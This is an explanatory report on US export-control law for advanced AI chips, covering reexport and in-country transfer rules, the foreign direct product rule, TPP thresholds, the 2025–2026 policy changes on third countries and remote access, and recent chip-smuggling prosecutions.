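# Reexport and In-Country Transfer Controls and the Diversion of AI Chips

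## What are reexport and in-country transfer controls, and how do they reach a chip that is already abroad?

Reexport and in-country transfer controls are the part of US export law that still applies to a product after it leaves the United States. They cover many sensitive goods, including the processors that train and run large AI models. A company in Malaysia may need a US license before sending such a chip to China or selling it to another company in the same building. Diversion usually means that a chip has reached a user, use or place that the rules forbid or that no license covers.

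The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR govern goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, and list controlled items in numbered entries. AI chips fall mainly under entry 3A090 and the servers that contain them under 4A090. Both are usually called advanced computing items.

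BIS first restricted these chips in October 2022. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which tightened the first rule, says the chips help in developing weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. By the US government's account, the Chinese government wants them for AI models that would help it overtake the armed forces of the United States and its allies. During the public comment period, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that the 2022 rule was too broad and that foreign producers, some of them Chinese, would fill the gap left by American goods. BIS replied that it shared the concern about unilateral controls and would keep its own as narrow as it could.

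Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, and many are shipped directly to buyers elsewhere in Asia, so a control that covered only exports from the United States would not apply to them.

### Export, reexport and in-country transfer

BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, defines these terms. An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States, as when a warehouse in Texas sends a server to a data center in Malaysia. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, as when the Malaysian data center sends the server on to Shanghai. An in-country transfer is "a change in end use or end user" within one foreign country.

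An in-country transfer doesn't require the item to move. Suppose two companies rent space in the same data hall in Johor, and one sells its servers to the other. The chips stay in their rack, but they have a new user, so a transfer has taken place. A change of purpose also counts, even if the owner stays the same. A university that buys chips for climate research and later uses them to design missiles has made an in-country transfer.

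The controls therefore apply to events. Keeping a chip with the same user for the same purpose meets none of the three definitions. But even after a lawful first sale, each later reexport or transfer must meet the rules in force on its date. BIS says this explicitly about the software keys that unlock hardware. If the first sale needed no license but the government later blacklists the user, the next shipment of hardware or keys to that user is subject to the new requirement.

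A stopover does not count as a destination, so a server shipped from Texas through Singapore to a buyer in Shanghai is an export to China. If a Singaporean company actually buys the server, uses it and sells it to a buyer in Shanghai a year later, the export to Singapore and the reexport to China each need their own check.

These definitions fit renting poorly because a customer who uses a chip over a network never takes possession of it. BIS (2026) announced a rule in November 2026 to stop buyers from using data centers in third countries to get around the limits on shipments.

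### How a chip made in Taiwan comes under US law

A company first has to determine whether an item is "subject to the EAR", meaning that BIS has jurisdiction over it, and then whether the transaction needs a license. BIS warns against confusing the two questions, since many items are subject to the EAR but need no license for most destinations.

The simplest basis for jurisdiction under the EAR is an item's location or origin. Everything inside the United States is subject to the EAR, including goods that are only passing through. Every item of US origin is also subject to the EAR wherever it is now, regardless of how much time has passed or how many owners it has had.

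A foreign-made product can also be subject to the EAR because it contains controlled US-origin content. For most destinations, the product stays outside the EAR if that content makes up 25 percent or less of its value. The limit is 10 percent for a few countries under the heaviest US restrictions, such as Iran and Cuba. These limits are called de minimis levels. For some goods BIS allows no de minimis share, so a single controlled US part brings the product under the EAR.

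The most important basis for US jurisdiction over AI chips abroad is the foreign direct product rule. It covers certain foreign-made items because they were made with US technology, software or equipment, even if they contain no US parts. The rule has several versions for different goods and countries. The version for advanced computing items, in section 734.9(h), has a product test and a destination test.

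The product must be on the list, which means entries 3A090 and 4A090 or one of several related entries, for instance those for equipment with encryption that also contains a controlled chip. It must also have the right kind of American ancestry, and there are two ways to have it:

- The item is the direct product of listed US-controlled technology or software.
- The item comes from a plant, or from a "major component" of a plant, that is itself the direct product of listed US technology or software. A major component is any equipment essential to production, and testing equipment counts.

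The destination test is met if the company knows that the item is going to "any location worldwide", so any destination satisfies it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept this worldwide reach in November 2026 even though it removed most of the rule that had introduced it.

Suppose a factory in Taiwan makes a chip designed by Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market. A second Taiwanese company builds the chip into a server, which is then flown to Malaysia. Neither the chip nor the server has ever been in the United States.

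1. *Location and origin.* The server is not in the United States, and the chip's place of manufacture is Taiwan. This ground fails.
2. *American content.* Say the server sells for $300,000 and contains $45,000 worth of controlled US-origin parts. The Taiwanese-made processors, which account for most of the price, do not count as US-origin parts. The share is 15 percent, below the 25 percent limit that applies to Malaysia, so this ground normally fails too. (It would succeed for a shipment to Iran.)
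3. *Foreign direct product rule.* The chip is on the list. The factory that etched it depends on American machines for essential steps, and one such machine is enough. The destination test is met automatically, and the rule expressly covers a chip that will go into a computer bound for anywhere in the world.

The chip is subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) from the day the factory finishes it. Shipping it from Taiwan to Malaysia requires the same export-control check as shipping it from Texas would, and so does any later reexport or transfer within Malaysia by the buyer.

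### Measuring the chip

Whether a chip belongs in entry 3A090 depends largely on its total processing performance, or TPP. The technical notes to the entry define it this way:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and AI models consist mostly of such steps. The formula doubles MacTOPS because manufacturers' data sheets count the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the data-sheet figure. The bit length is the size of the input numbers. Multiplying by it puts a chip that does many low-precision calculations on the same scale as one that does fewer higher-precision ones. If a chip has several processing units, their values are added together, and if it can work at several bit lengths,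 the highest result counts.

The most powerful standard version of Nvidia's H100 has an advertised speed of 3,958 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data. Without sparsity, which the technical notes exclude, the speed is half that, or 1,979 trillion, so the TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The TPP is the same with 16-bit numbers because the H100 processes them at half the speed.

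The main threshold is 4,800, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that. The A100, the previous generation, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 4,992, just over the threshold. A second test divides TPP by the chip's area, so that a company can't escape the rule by selling several small, dense chips instead of one large one.

BIS rewrote the entry in 2023 partly to make this arithmetic easier, after a commenter complained that only a small group of specialists could understand the rules. BIS did not agree that the rules were that hard to understand. For a license application, the exporter adds up the TPP of every chip in the shipment, according to the regulations as republished on the website CustomsMobile. A server with eight H100s has a total TPP of 126,656.

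### What triggers a license

An advanced computing item subject to the EAR can require a license because of where it is going, who ultimately owns the company receiving it, or what that company is or will do with it.

*Destination.* BIS sorts countries into lettered groups. Country Group D:5, which comes up most often with chips, contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The chip rules name Macau alongside D:5. They also require licenses for some other countries, and BIS lengthened that list in November 2026. The EAR's general ban on unlicensed shipments to listed countries mentions only exports and reexports, but the chip rules apply "to or within" the countries they name. A sale between two companies in the same listed country can therefore need a license because of its location alone.

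*Headquarters.* A license is also required, wherever the chip is, if the receiving company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The Frankfurt subsidiary of a Chinese company needs a license for chips that neighboring German companies can buy freely. If one of those companies sells its racks to the subsidiary, that in-country transfer also needs a license. Some companies doubted that this requirement was still in force because BIS had stopped enforcing a later rule that overlapped with it. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS said the requirement predates the suspended rule and applies everywhere outside the United States. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, reads the guidance the same way.

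Some end uses and end users require a license almost regardless of country. Examples are supercomputers in China and the companies and institutions on the Entity List, BIS's published list of foreign organizations it considers a risk. The data-center rule of November 2026 also treats certain rented computing as a restricted end use.

A company may be able to use a license exception, a standing permission for transactions that meet set conditions, but some of the prohibitions below have no license exception.

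### Knowledge, and who is liable

BIS's *§ 736.2 General prohibitions and determination of applicability* sets out ten bans, which differ in what a person has to know to violate them. The first, on shipments to listed countries, does not mention knowledge, so a company that sends a controlled chip to a listed country has broken the rule even if it misread the list. The fifth, on forbidden uses and users, applies only to someone who acts "knowingly".

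The EAR define "knowledge" broadly. BIS counts both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. Investigators may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or deliberate effort not to find out, so a seller gains little protection by not asking questions. BIS guidance tells companies to look for "red flags", abnormal circumstances suggesting that the goods are headed somewhere they should not go. One example would be a trading firm with no data center that orders 500 servers and declines help installing them.

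General Prohibition Ten goes further than the rest by barring anyone from selling, buying, moving, storing, financing, servicing or even using an item while knowing that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. Suppose a university in Indonesia buys second-hand servers in good faith and learns a year later that an earlier owner had reexported them illegally. The purchase was legal, but once the university knows, running a calculation on the servers is a violation, and so is selling them or paying for repairs. No license exception applies, so the university would need specific permission from BIS. The same ban applies to the manufacturer's technicians and the bank if they know the servers' history. On paper, this makes a diverted chip a poor asset, because nobody who knows its history may use, trade or service it without permission.

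Liability for a forbidden resale falls first on whoever carries it out. The foreign holder who ships the chip onward is the reexporter and must get the license. Foreign companies are covered because BIS defines a "person" to include citizens of any country and any firm. The duty also applies to a holder that never dealt with the American seller. Morrison Foerster points out that the data-center rule explicitly binds whoever possesses the chip, including someone with no part in the original sale.

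The original seller is not automatically liable for what a customer does later, but it is liable if it knew. Under section 764.2, BIS can also pursue anyone who conspired in the violation, or who bought, transported, financed or helped negotiate a deal over the item while knowing of a violation. A seller that exported under a license must also follow the license's conditions, which may include duties concerning the customer. In a typical chain of manufacturer, server builder, data center, broker and final buyer, the broker who ships the servers to China is the clearest violator. The final buyer is also liable if it knew, and the case against everyone further up the chain depends on evidence of what they knew and when. Even if a broker in another country broke US law, American investigators may not be able to reach them.

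### The objection that this is US law on foreign soil

A Malaysian company that sells a Taiwanese-made server to another Malaysian company in Malaysia might reasonably ask why US law would apply to the sale. States normally make law for their own territory and nationals, and here the goods, the parties and the place are all foreign.

The complaint dates back to at least 1982, when the Reagan administration forbade foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies to supply equipment for a gas pipeline from the Soviet Union to Western Europe. The European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality, and that a state cannot claim power over people abroad merely because they hold something American. A court in The Hague agreed in substance and ordered the Dutch subsidiary of an American company to deliver its goods despite the embargo. Washington withdrew the measures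 that November. Today's foreign direct product rule goes further than the pipeline ban in one respect, because it can bind a company with no American parent and no American license agreement.

The usual American defense is that jurisdiction depends on the technology rather than the territory. Defenders argue that nobody has to use American design software or chipmaking machines, and that those who do accept the conditions attached to them. They add that a state may protect itself against serious threats that arise abroad, and that the controls would be ineffective if any middleman could defeat them with one resale. The EAR themselves contain little justification for this reach. BIS states that Part 734 defines only how much of the government's legal authority the regulations use, not the full extent of that authority. The bureau promises that its officials will act "with due care" in other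 countries, follow the host government's laws where possible and respect US international commitments. It also states that complying with the EAR does not excuse anyone from complying with local law, or vice versa.

That last provision respects foreign law but leaves a company unable to comply with both if foreign and American law conflict. The argument from consent is also fairly strong for a data center that signed a purchase contract with export terms, but rather weak for the third owner of a used server whose link to the United States is a machine in a Taiwanese factory. For that owner, the American case rests on national security, and in practice on leverage. BIS can issue a denial order that cuts a foreign company off from goods subject to the EAR, and General Prohibition Four then forbids everyone else, in any country, to take part in the dealings that the order bans. A company that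 needs American technology to stay in business therefore has good reason to comply, even if it disputes American jurisdiction.

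## How have US rules treated third countries and rented computing since 2022?

The first chip rule, in October 2022, was almost entirely about China. A company needed a license to send advanced computing items to China or transfer them within China, and BIS added Macau in January 2023. The foreign direct product rule for these chips was much narrower than it is now. It applied to a Taiwanese-made server mainly when the shipper knew the server was bound for China. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could usually buy the same server without a license.

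### The 2023 rule and the AI Diffusion Rule

The October 2023 rule, which took effect that November, ended unrestricted sales to such subsidiaries by introducing the headquarters test. BIS also extended the destination requirement to about 40 more countries, including Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Nvidia had designed two chips, the A800 and H800, to stay just under a 2022 limit on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. BIS stopped using that speed to decide which chips to control, which brought both chips under control.

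Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia stayed off the list, so a locally owned data center in Johor, Malaysia, could still buy as many H100s as Nvidia would sell it.

In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) replaced the list with a license requirement for the whole world. This AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers:

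- *Eighteen allies*, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan. Companies based there could buy chips for use there under a license exception.
- *Most other countries*, including India, Poland, Singapore and Malaysia. Each had a cap of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.
- *Macau and the D:5 countries*, for which BIS would normally refuse a license.

Small orders did not count toward the caps. A buyer in the middle tier could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, under a license exception. The buyer had to certify that it met the conditions. Shipments of 3.2 million TPP or more (about 200 H100s) also required advance notice to BIS, according to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra. Large cloud companies could apply for a standing authorization to build data centers in many countries. A company based in the top tier had to keep at least 75 percent of its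 AI computing power in that tier and could put no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. The rule also covered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) notes that this part applied only to the most advanced models whose developers keep the weights private.

Nvidia strongly opposed the rule, as did several governments. The European Union objected that it put ten member states in the top tier but not the other seventeen, although they all share a single market. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that BIS would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

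A separate rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), requires chip factories to presume that an advanced processor is a controlled data-center chip unless they can show otherwise. BIS narrowed the ways to rebut that presumption in November 2026.

### Eighteen months without a replacement

The replacement took a year and a half. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes BIS as relatively inactive for most of that time. The worldwide requirement stayed in the regulations, but exporters could ignore it for most buyers. Reuters reported in *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026) that billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips that the rule would have restricted went to data centers used by Chinese AI companies.

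In September 2025, BIS issued a rule that extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates. It suspended the rule for one year that November, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension from November 9, 2026 through January 10, 2027.

In January 2026 BIS relaxed its policy on some sales to China itself. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), exporters still need a license, but BIS now reviews certain applications case by case instead of presuming denial. According to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026), a chip qualifies for this review only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is within a set limit. Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 but more memory, qualifies, while the newer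 B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, does not.

ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that the exporter must show that the total computing power it sends will not exceed half of what American customers have received for use in the United States. It must also confirm that no chips will go to military or intelligence users, and describe how the buyer screens customers to keep such users from getting remote access. If the buyer plans to rent out the chips, BIS wants a list of intended remote users with ties to China, Russia, Iran or five other places.

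Covington points out that the policy covers only exports from the United States. A Malaysian company that wants to send used H200s to Shanghai still faces a presumption of denial, even though Nvidia might get a license to ship new ones to the same buyer.

Guidance issued on May 31, 2026 then confirmed that the headquarters test still applied. Companies had doubted this because the AI Diffusion Rule had moved the test from section 744.23 of the EAR to section 742.6, as Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026) explains.

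The guidance implied that some data centers already held chips they had received without a required license. General Prohibition Ten would normally bar a company from running or repairing chips it knew had been received this way. BIS therefore told "bona fide operators" that the guidance did not require them to stop using, storing, servicing or disposing of their chips "until further notice". Holland & Knight notes that BIS did not define a bona fide operator, so a data center cannot be sure whether it qualifies.

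### The five countries

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, 2026, formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. It restored the 2023 country list and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unusually high risk of diversion. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

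Buyers with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent do not need a license in these five countries if the seller reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore keep adding chips to its data center in Johor without a license, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. Any later sale of the American company's old servers to that competitor would also need a license.

Suppose a server with eight H100s goes from its Taiwanese manufacturer to a trading firm in Singapore, then to a data center in Malaysia. The data center resells it to another Malaysian company, which ships it to China. In the table, the firms in Singapore and Malaysia are locally owned, none is on a blacklist, and nobody knows of the final shipment until it happens.

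| Rules in force | Taiwan to Singapore | Singapore to Malaysia | Resale within Malaysia | Malaysia to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | No license | No license | No license | License |
| October 2023 | No license | No license | No license | License |
| AI Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | License or exception | License or exception | License or exception | License |
| May 2025 to November 18, 2026 | No license in practice | No license in practice | No license in practice | License |
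| Since November 19, 2026 | License | License | License | License |

Shipping the server to China has required a license throughout. Before November 2026, however, BIS had no occasion to examine the server until that shipment, which the shipper had every reason to hide. BIS can now question the buyer three times before the server is shipped to China.

Some of these answers would change under different assumptions. If the second Malaysian company had a Chinese parent, a resale from November 2023 onward would have needed a license. If the Taiwanese manufacturer knew from the start that the server was going to China, the first shipment would have needed a license even in 2022.

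### Renting the chips instead

Until November 2026 the Chinese customer in this example could also have left the server in Malaysia and rented it, which would have been simpler. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing power over a network is not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that US export controls therefore did not stop a data center from serving customers in countries where the chips could not be shipped. Similarly, in BIS's view, no software export took place if a foreign customer used a program on an American server but could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

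BIS qualified its position on computing power in May 2025, on the day it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. It warned that selling chips to a cloud provider could require a license if the seller knew the provider would train AI models for companies based in China or another D:5 country. The warning was based on older controls on weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence, so it applied only if the seller also knew the model would be used for such a purpose. Training an ordinary commercial chatbot for a Chinese company remained legal.

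The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. The bill would amend the statute to give BIS explicit power over remote access to controlled items, in addition to its power over exports, reexports and in-country transfers.

### How section 744.24 works

The November 2026 rule instead attaches the license requirement to the hardware. Under the new section 744.24, a company needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced computing items anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data center that supplies more than 12,000,000 TPP to customers that are based in Macau or a D:5 country or have an ultimate parent there. The exclusion for American buyers in the five countries does not apply to this requirement.

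Dividing the threshold by a chip's TPP gives the number of chips:

- *A100* (TPP 4,992): 2,404 chips exceed the threshold.
- *H100 or H200* (15,832): 758 chips, or 95 servers of eight.
- *B200* (about 36,000): 334 chips.

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. H800s have the same TPP as H100s, so the cluster would have been 2.7 times the threshold. A Chinese company can still rent several hundred modern chips without anyone needing a license under this section. That is enough to run models for many users, but few by the standards of the leading laboratories.

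TPP measures the speed of the hardware, and the threshold contains no unit of time. On the face of it, renting 700 H100s for a year stays under the limit, while renting 800 for a weekend exceeds it. It is also unclear how to count customers, because the BIS document refers in one place to supplying "companies" and in another to "an entity". Two unrelated Chinese customers with 500 H100s each would be over the threshold if counted together and under it if counted separately.

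The threshold also applies to a customer's combined computing power across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a customer has 400 H100s in Johor and 400 in Bangkok, and the operator runs the two sites as one system, the total is 12.7 million TPP. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

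The rule also covers data centers that later change how they use their chips. Suppose a German operator buys 2,000 H100s in 2027 for European customers and a year later rents half of them to a company in Beijing. BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer, so the owner or operator usually needs a license before renting them out. The allowance for small amounts of American content does not remove this requirement, because the rule still applies to covered US-origin items after they are built into a foreign product.

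The section does not seem to cover chips inside the United States. A chip that an American company buys and installs in Virginia is never exported, reexported or transferred as the EAR defines those terms, even if the company rents it to a Chinese customer.

BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that online retailers and social media companies use to choose which products or videos to show. BIS says these do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption spares a large and mostly harmless business, but the chips that run recommender systems can also train language models. An operator that relies on the exemption has to know what its customer is computing, and customers often treat that as confidential.

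Data centers that already supplied Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". BIS will consider applications case by case. The rule separately gives some shipments already in transit 30 days of conditional relief.

### The dispute over the rule

BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". Since 2023 a Chinese-owned company has needed a license to buy these chips anywhere in the world, and it makes little sense to stop the purchase but let the company rent the same chips from someone else. BIS argues that this computing power can train and run models that help with weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

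The case is strongest for training, because the customer keeps the finished model after the rental ends. It is weaker for running a model day to day, because the operator can end the customer's access at any time, which is not possible with an ordinary chip smuggled into China.

Lawyers have concentrated on how the rule treats past activity. Morrison Foerster writes that BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centers that served Chinese customers remotely. Operators might contest them because BIS's published position for 17 years was that renting out computing power fell outside its rules, as Wiley's account of the 2009 and 2014 opinions shows. An operator could also argue that it has always used its chips to serve paying customers and that a new customer changes neither the use nor the user. In the rule, BIS answers that argument for the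 future by making supply above the threshold an end use in its own right, but this answer is much less convincing for contracts signed before November 2026.

The government also produced the rule in an unusual way. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff, had written it and directed its release. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. This does not make the rule invalid, but the officials who must interpret the threshold and decide on licenses did not draft it.

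John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, welcomed the new rule, saying it closed loopholes that China had exploited for years. Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official, told Reuters that it would affect China far more than blacklisting a single company. Nvidia declined to comment to Reuters. Companies can file formal objections until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be among the main subjects.

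China objected the day after the announcement. A foreign ministry spokesperson called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), and accused Washington of interfering in normal trade between China and other countries. The rule gives the charge of coercion some support, because BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or a lower status under US export rules. A government in Southeast Asia could therefore face these penalties for declining to enforce an American regulation.

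China's commerce ministry went further and threatened countermeasures if the United States persists, according to *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (Global Times, 2026). President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the rule took effect. Both leaders spoke warmly of relations between their countries, but *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the dispute over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

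## How do controlled AI chips reach China, and how many do?

Smugglers have moved AI chips into China mainly by buying them openly and lying about where they were going. In most of the cases American prosecutors have brought since 2025, a company that looked legitimate bought the chips and shipped them to a Southeast Asian destination that did not require a license at the time, and someone there sent them on to China. Nobody knows the total, but a leading estimate for 2024 alone ranges from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips.

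### The usual route

1. *The purchase.* A company in the United States orders chips or servers and says that they are for itself or for a customer in a permitted country. A domestic sale is not an export, so it needs no license. If the buyer already plans to send the chips to China, however, General Prohibition Ten forbids the purchase. The federal smuggling statute also covers anyone who buys or hides goods knowing that they are meant for illegal export.
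2. *The first shipment.* The goods leave for Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand. Until November 2026 a locally owned buyer there needed no license, so the papers could look valid at departure, as EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) notes of shipments in the Los Angeles case. But a shipper who knows that the servers will go on to Shanghai has exported them to China without a license. Exporters must also file an accurate electronic declaration for any shipment worth $2,500 or more, and a knowingly false one is a separate crime.
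3. *The onward shipment.* A freight company or trading firm sends the goods to mainland China or Hong Kong. This is an unlicensed reexport.

The US cases mostly concern people in the United States who, prosecutors say, knew the real destination from the start.

### The American cases

In August 2025 prosecutors in Los Angeles charged Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang with exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China without a license. The two ran ALX Solutions, a company founded shortly after the first chip rule of October 2022. According to the Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint Alleging They Illegally Shipped*, ALX made at least 21 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. ALX received payment from companies in Hong Kong and China, one of which sent $1 million in January 2024, and none from the declared recipients.

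Freifeld of Reuters reported that ALX bought more than 200 H100s from Super Micro, an American server maker, between August 2023 and July 2024, and declared end users in Singapore and Japan. Such fraud is hard for a supplier to spot because it sees its customer's payment but not who paid the customer. Prosecutors say the two defendants' phones held messages about shipping through Malaysia to evade US law. The complaint is an allegation, and neither defendant entered a plea at the first hearing.

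The Tampa case, from November 2025, appears to involve less money. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens And Chinese Nationals Arrested For Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes Janford Realtor, a Florida company that never took part in a property deal. Prosecutors allege that four people used it as a front to buy Nvidia chips and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand, and that the four received more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. One of them allegedly supplied chips through an Alabama electronics company.

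Two shipments between October 2024 and January 2025 allegedly took 400 A100s to China. Investigators stopped two more, which would have carried 50 H200s and ten supercomputers containing H100s. The 400 A100s have a combined TPP of about 2 million, a sixth of what a data center may now supply to Chinese customers without triggering the remote-access rule.

#### Houston

In the Houston case, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Prosecutors valued the chips that reached China at about $50 million, according to Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips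 to China*.

The Wire China used court documents to trace one order. On January 15, 2025, a company called Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later Hsu paid the same sum to Lenovo, a computer maker that is not a defendant, as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 circuit boards carrying 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s.

Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, who have pleaded not guilty. In *Criminal Complaint*, a BIS agent's sworn statement against Gong, O'Neill (2025) alleges that warehouse workers whom Gong hired as "engineers" replaced Nvidia's labels with those of "SANDKYAN", which investigators believe is a fake company, and that export declarations listed the contents as "adapters" or "contactor controllers". One worker told agents that the addresses came through an encrypted group chat of 20 to 30 people, and that Gong paid in cash or by check. In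 May 2025 agents, one of them undercover, visited a New Jersey warehouse, watched people relabel the chips and then detained the goods.

Yuan runs the Virginia subsidiary of a large Beijing technology company. Prosecutors accuse him of recruiting people to inspect the relabeled chips, agreeing that the inspectors would not mention China, and discussing a cover story to get detained goods released.

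A change in US policy complicated Gong and Yuan's trial. Hours after the Justice Department announced the charges in December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved customers in China. Defense lawyers argued that records of his deliberations might help prove their client's innocence. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026) reported that Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors in June 2026 to hand over unpublished White House communications and had indicated that refusal would warrant dismissing the case. He withdrew the demand within weeks and delayed the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026).

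The prosecutors' legal argument looks strong, because a shipment must comply with the rules in force when it is made, and even the relaxed policy requires a license. But prosecutors may find it harder to persuade a jury that the chips were too dangerous to sell, because the president has since agreed to allow their sale.

Hoyt's order concerned disclosure and did not exclude any evidence. EconoTimes reports that a judge excluded key evidence in one of the five prosecutions it reviewed, but it does not identify the case or give the grounds. American judges usually exclude evidence because investigators obtained it unlawfully, it is unreliable, or it would unfairly prejudice a jury. Such a ruling limits what prosecutors can show at trial but does not decide whether the chips went to China.

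#### The October 2026 arrest and the national total

On October 1, 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California company called EarthMade Computer. According to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026), the indictment accuses Lui of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China. An FBI official also said Lui had allegedly sold them to the Chinese government. No court has convicted Lui.

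Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, reports further allegations that EarthMade bought servers in 2023 and 2024, named false end users and sent the goods through Malaysia and Singapore. It allegedly received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and sent them from California to Malaysia. An alleged accomplice later told an official there that the servers had gone on to a buyer in China. If that is accurate, the statement is unusually direct evidence of reexport, which investigators otherwise have to infer from payments and shipping records.

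In a joint statement of November 16, 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) counted seventeen defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration. The four cases above account for eleven of them if Hao Global counts as a defendant. The Department of Justice also charged three people over servers made by Super Micro and another three in Georgia over servers allegedly routed through Thailand. These add up to seventeen, but the statement does not list the cases.

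Press counts are lower because they omit some cases. In *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, Dennis (2026) counts eleven people in four cases and about $974 million. That sum combines the value of servers that allegedly reached China with attempted exports and wire payments, so it does not measure how much hardware arrived.

### Prosecutions in Taiwan and Singapore

Other governments have brought cases under their own laws. On August 24, 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people over 130 servers containing B300s, one of Nvidia's newest chips. EconoTimes reports that 74 of the servers allegedly entered China. Such servers normally hold eight chips each, so the 74 would contain about 590.

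Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 for allegedly lying to server suppliers about who would end up with the equipment, in transactions worth about $390 million. Singapore's government said the servers had gone on to Malaysia, but it did not know whether that was their final destination. Singapore does not consider itself obliged to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, but lying to a supplier is a crime there whatever the goods are. A conviction would therefore not establish that any chips reached China, because prosecutors do not have to prove it.

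### Chinese-owned companies in the United States

Some chips may reach Chinese-controlled companies without smuggling. CBS News reported in November 2026 that US-based companies with Chinese owners had obtained advanced Nvidia chips. Some of these companies then leased or sold the chips to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

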